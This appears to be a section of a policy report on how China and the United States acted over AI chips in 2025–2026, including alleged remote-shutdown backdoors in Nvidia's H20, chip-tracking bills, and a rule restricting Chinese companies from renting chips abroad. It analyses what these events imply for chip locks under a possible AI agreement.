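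## How China and the United States have acted over AI chips since 2025

No government is known to have remotely shut down another country's AI chips. But in 2025 China accused an American company of building that ability into chips it sold in China, and in 2026 the United States moved to cut Chinese firms off from chips they were renting abroad. These events are the closest available evidence of how governments would treat a lock on AI chips, although neither took place under an agreement to limit AI.

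### The accusation against Nvidia

The dispute grew out of an American attempt to stop chip smuggling. In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would have given the Commerce Department six months to require a way of checking the location of exported AI chips. Earlier that month Bill Foster, a physicist and Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the House version, had told Reuters that he also wanted to prevent chips from starting unless they were properly licensed for export. His idea was close to an operating licence. The bill required only location checks, but both proposals were public, and people in Beijing could read about them.

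In April 2025, the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20, Nvidia's main AI chip for China, which Nvidia had weakened to stay within American export limits. In mid-July, the administration said it would allow sales again. On 31 July, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the chip. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking and said American AI experts had described Nvidia's technology for tracking and remotely shutting down chips as mature. It published no technical evidence that the H20 could be tracked or shut down remotely.

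Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. On 5 August its chief security officer, David Reber, also rejected off-switches in principle, arguing that they would help hackers. He compared them to the Clipper chip, a 1990s American encryption device with a built-in way for the government to listen in.

Nvidia's denial could not settle the matter, because a buyer can't easily prove that a chip with tens of billions of transistors has no hidden function, and the company could not guarantee what Congress would require of its next chip. In mid-August, Reuters reported that American officials had secretly placed trackers in some shipments of AI servers to catch smugglers. The trackers were not in the chips themselves, but the report made China's suspicions harder to dismiss.

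### What Beijing told Chinese companies

China discouraged use of the H20 without banning it outright. According to Bloomberg, officials sent companies notices in August advising against the chip, especially for government or national security work. Nvidia soon told some suppliers to stop production. China had another grievance besides the alleged backdoor. The Financial Times reported that Chinese leaders had taken offence when Howard Lutnick, the American Commerce Secretary, said that the United States did not sell China even its third-best chips and wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology.

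In September, the Financial Times reported that the internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China. Officials had reportedly concluded that Chinese chips were now about as good as the foreign ones that companies could legally buy. In November, Reuters reported a broader rule requiring new data centres that had received any state money to use only domestic chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove their foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, and officials would decide on the others case by case.

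Beijing became more flexible when the United States offered a better chip. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200 if the American government received 25% of the revenue. The H200 has more than six times the computing power of the H20. Chinese customs officers at first turned the H200 away, but in late January 2026, according to Reuters, Beijing approved the import of several hundred thousand, mostly for three big internet companies.

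This opening did not lead to steady trade. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Washington still allowed H200 sales case by case in December 2026, but Nvidia had stopped selling the licensed chips. Nvidia told investors to expect no revenue from China, although it had made $2.4 billion there in the previous quarter from less advanced chips.

### The American bills

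The version of the Chip Security Act that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 is less demanding than the earlier one. It would give the Commerce Department a year, instead of six months, to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. The mechanism must help show whether someone has illegally diverted a chip. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026) points out that it could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure such as periodic audits at the buyer's site. The department would choose among these, so an exported chip might need no new circuitry.

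The bill also states that it does not require off-switches. This only partly answers the Chinese regulator's most serious charge, because not requiring off-switches is a weaker assurance than forbidding them, and a later Congress could change either rule. A buyer that accepts location-reporting firmware on a chip also has to trust every later update to it.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chipmakers, opposed the bill in March 2026. Rehman, a blogger with no legal training, assumes that the association's pressure led to the longer deadlines. In November, however, Foster said Nvidia had privately told him that the tracking requirements were technically feasible, according to Newsroom America's summary of a report in MIT Technology Review.

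This does not mean that Nvidia also thought remote shutdown was feasible, or that its earlier denial was false, because a location check is much easier to build than a lock that can withstand tampering by the chip's owner.

Supporters tried to pass the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. One of the other two, Senator Jim Banks's AI Overwatch Act, became part of the Senate version in July 2026 (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). That month Beijing denounced the chip measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

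On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the measures. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) describes this as his first public support for them. Faisal reports that Scott's approval was the last one the sponsors needed before adding the measures to the final bill. Congressional leaders had not released the final text by 4 December, so the provisions could still change. The table compares the three bills with the November rule on renting chips abroad.

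| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What it restricts | Effect on chips already in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote-access rule | In force | Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in other countries | The chips keep running, but Chinese customers may lose access |
| AI Overwatch Act | Cleared for the defence bill | Sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, for at least 18 months; also remote access | None on chips in China |
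| Chip Security Act | Cleared for the defence bill | Diversion of exported chips, through location tracking or inventories | Could reveal that a chip has moved, but would not stop it |
| MATCH Act | Cleared for the defence bill | Sales and servicing of advanced chipmaking machines | None directly, but replacements become harder to make |

None of these measures would create an operating licence for chips. The MATCH Act comes closest in one respect, because companies such as ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China. A factory that already owned the machines would then need repeated American approval to maintain them. The act would also slow a hardware purge, since a country replacing its American chips needs somewhere to manufacture the new ones.

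On 30 November, without waiting for the law, Nvidia announced that "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States would have to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for American government audits. Nvidia has disclosed this tracking openly, so it is not the secret backdoor that the company denied in 2025. But it still shows foreign customers that Nvidia's terms may change after a sale.

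### Cutting off rented computing power

American export rules had long barred Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's best chips, but they could still rent them in other countries, and they rushed to secure this capacity while they could. The best-documented case is Moonshot AI, the Beijing developer of the Kimi models. In July 2026, it stopped taking new subscriptions after releasing Kimi K3 because it was short of computing power, according to *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (Shen, 2026). By early November, it was reportedly looking for Nvidia chips at European neoclouds (Hess, 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*). It also had a $150 million deal to use Blackwell chips in Indonesia.

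The United States restricted such arrangements on 19 November. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a supplier to have a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that it knows will provide significant computing power to companies based in China or other countries under American arms embargoes. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure used in export law. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by splitting the work among several small sites.

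The rule applies to chips that exporters have already delivered. A data centre needs a licence to start selling this much computing power to Chinese companies, even if it bought the chips for other customers. A data centre that was already doing so has 90 days, until about 17 February 2027, to get a licence or face "future export restrictions". Officials will decide each application individually.

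This withdraws computing power but, unlike a lapsed operating licence, does not stop the chips themselves. American officials cannot stop the chips in an Indonesian data centre, so they rely on the operator, which wants to keep buying American chips, to turn customers away. The bureau also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter controls on chip exports. This sort of pressure would not work on a data centre in China, because its owner would have no reason to cut itself off.

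The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts on social media. The exemption resembles the proposal to let locked chips always run certain approved workloads, but it requires the data centre to know what its customers are doing. It should reduce the harm to ordinary businesses but not to AI developers.

Moonshot abandoned the Indonesian deal in the same week that the United States announced the rule, according to The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. The prospect of needing a licence was apparently enough to make the company drop the deal.

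Customers may also be unsure of their legal position. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule makes "contestable" claims about the legal status of earlier arrangements in which Chinese companies used foreign data centres. A company could therefore lose its access and also face questions about whether it was ever entitled to it. The decision-makers have changed as well. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule, although the bureau administers it. A state that depended on an American key holder would have to consider which part of the US government controlled the key.

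### Fear of a switch and the older drive for self-sufficiency

The events of 2025 support the view that the power to shut down chips remotely provokes resistance. American politicians talked about tracking and disabling chips, and China's government treated the H20 as a security risk, although Nvidia denied that any such function existed and nobody publicly showed otherwise. A shutdown function that the chip's maker advertised would probably cause more alarm, at least if China had not agreed to it.

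But China had other reasons to discourage foreign chips. It had been trying to build its own chip industry for more than a decade, and the United States had restricted its access to advanced AI chips since 2022. These restrictions gave Chinese companies good reason to look for other suppliers, even if no chip could be shut down remotely. An official who wanted them to buy from Huawei would have found the accusation against Nvidia useful whether or not it was true. The summons also came just after American and Chinese negotiators met in Stockholm to discuss tariffs, so it may have been partly a bargaining move.

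The two motives should lead to different restrictions. A government that feared a hidden switch would keep foreign chips out of sensitive work, however good they were. It would be especially wary of relying on very powerful chips, because it would lose more if they stopped. A government that wanted to protect domestic chipmakers would block only the foreign chips that those companies could match.

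The August notices fit a fear of remote shutdown, because they singled out government and security work. The September order and the January approval of the H200 fit a desire to protect domestic chipmakers. Nvidia made both the H20 and the H200 under the same American government, but China was more willing to import the H200, which it could not easily replace. The November rule on state-funded data centres fits either motive. Fear of remote shutdown therefore seems to have influenced where China would use American chips more than whether it would buy them.

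Chinese companies behaved as if they were even less worried. When a company rents chips in Indonesia or Europe, the operator can close its account at any time, without any special hardware. Moonshot accepted that risk because it would otherwise have had too little computing power. A government has more reason to refuse such a risk for its armed forces.

The United States would have learned little about China's motives from the purchasing restrictions alone. If it had wanted to sell locked chips as part of an agreement, it could have mistaken China's ordinary industrial policy for preparations to withdraw. China could have mistaken an American measure against smuggling for a first step towards the power to shut down chips remotely. Both mistakes would contribute to the kind of spiral that Jervis described.

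### Whether the losses would deter

Moonshot's experience supports one premise of the deterrence argument, that losing access to advanced chips would hurt. For example, if losing rented chips halved a company's rate of progress, a company that started six months behind its American rivals would be a year behind after twelve months. But Moonshot was already short of computing power, and larger Chinese companies with more chips of their own might suffer less.

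The harm to companies is also a poor measure of how much loss their government would accept. In 2025 Beijing kept Chinese companies from buying chips they wanted. It evidently thought that domestic production, security or a stronger bargaining position was worth some loss of computing power. China lost fairly little by giving up the H20 because the chip was weak, and the approval of the H200 suggests that Beijing's resistance had a limit. But a key holder that relied on Chinese companies' eagerness for chips to judge what China would lose by leaving the agreement would probably overestimate the loss.

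The November rule also did not test whether a threat could change China's conduct. It was meant to deny Chinese companies computing power, and it did not offer to restore access if China stopped some activity or accepted some limit on AI. Under an AI agreement, by contrast, a state that withdrew could expect to get its licences back if it returned, provided it trusted the key holder.

The rule also reduced American leverage. While Chinese companies depended on rented chips, the United States could have threatened to end their access, or offered to preserve it in return for restraint. It can still offer to restore access, but Chinese companies now know how quickly they could lose it again, and some may decide that using slower domestic chips is safer than renting faster ones abroad.

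Others may try to get chips secretly. Shortly before the rule, Bloomberg reported on documents that appeared to show Moonshot renting 32 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips inside China, where American rules ban them. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) reports that Moonshot disputes the documents. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Jensen Huang of Nvidia acknowledged that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. The new rule could make smuggled chips more attractive by closing a legal alternative, though it did not cause the smuggling. By early December the rule had been in force for little more than two weeks, too short a time to show how most companies would respond.

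None of these measures involved the exchange of commitments at the centre of an AI agreement. China did not consent to American controls, and the United States did not limit its own AI development in return. The two countries had not agreed which violations would lead to China losing access to chips. American policy also changed several times, with the H20 chip going from permitted to banned and back within about three months. China had little reason to believe that good behaviour would keep its supply secure, so its distrust is weak evidence about how it would respond to mutual limits with reliable assurances.

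China would still enter any negotiations with that distrust, and probably with fewer American chips. If the AI Overwatch Act becomes law, Nvidia will not be able to sell Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, while Beijing is steering state-funded data centres towards Chinese chips. Both policies reduce the share of China's computing power that the United States could shut down. By the time engineers have a working lock, an agreement might have to cover mostly Chinese-made chips. The United States could not use its export rules to add locks to those chips, so China would have to build them in or let others do so.
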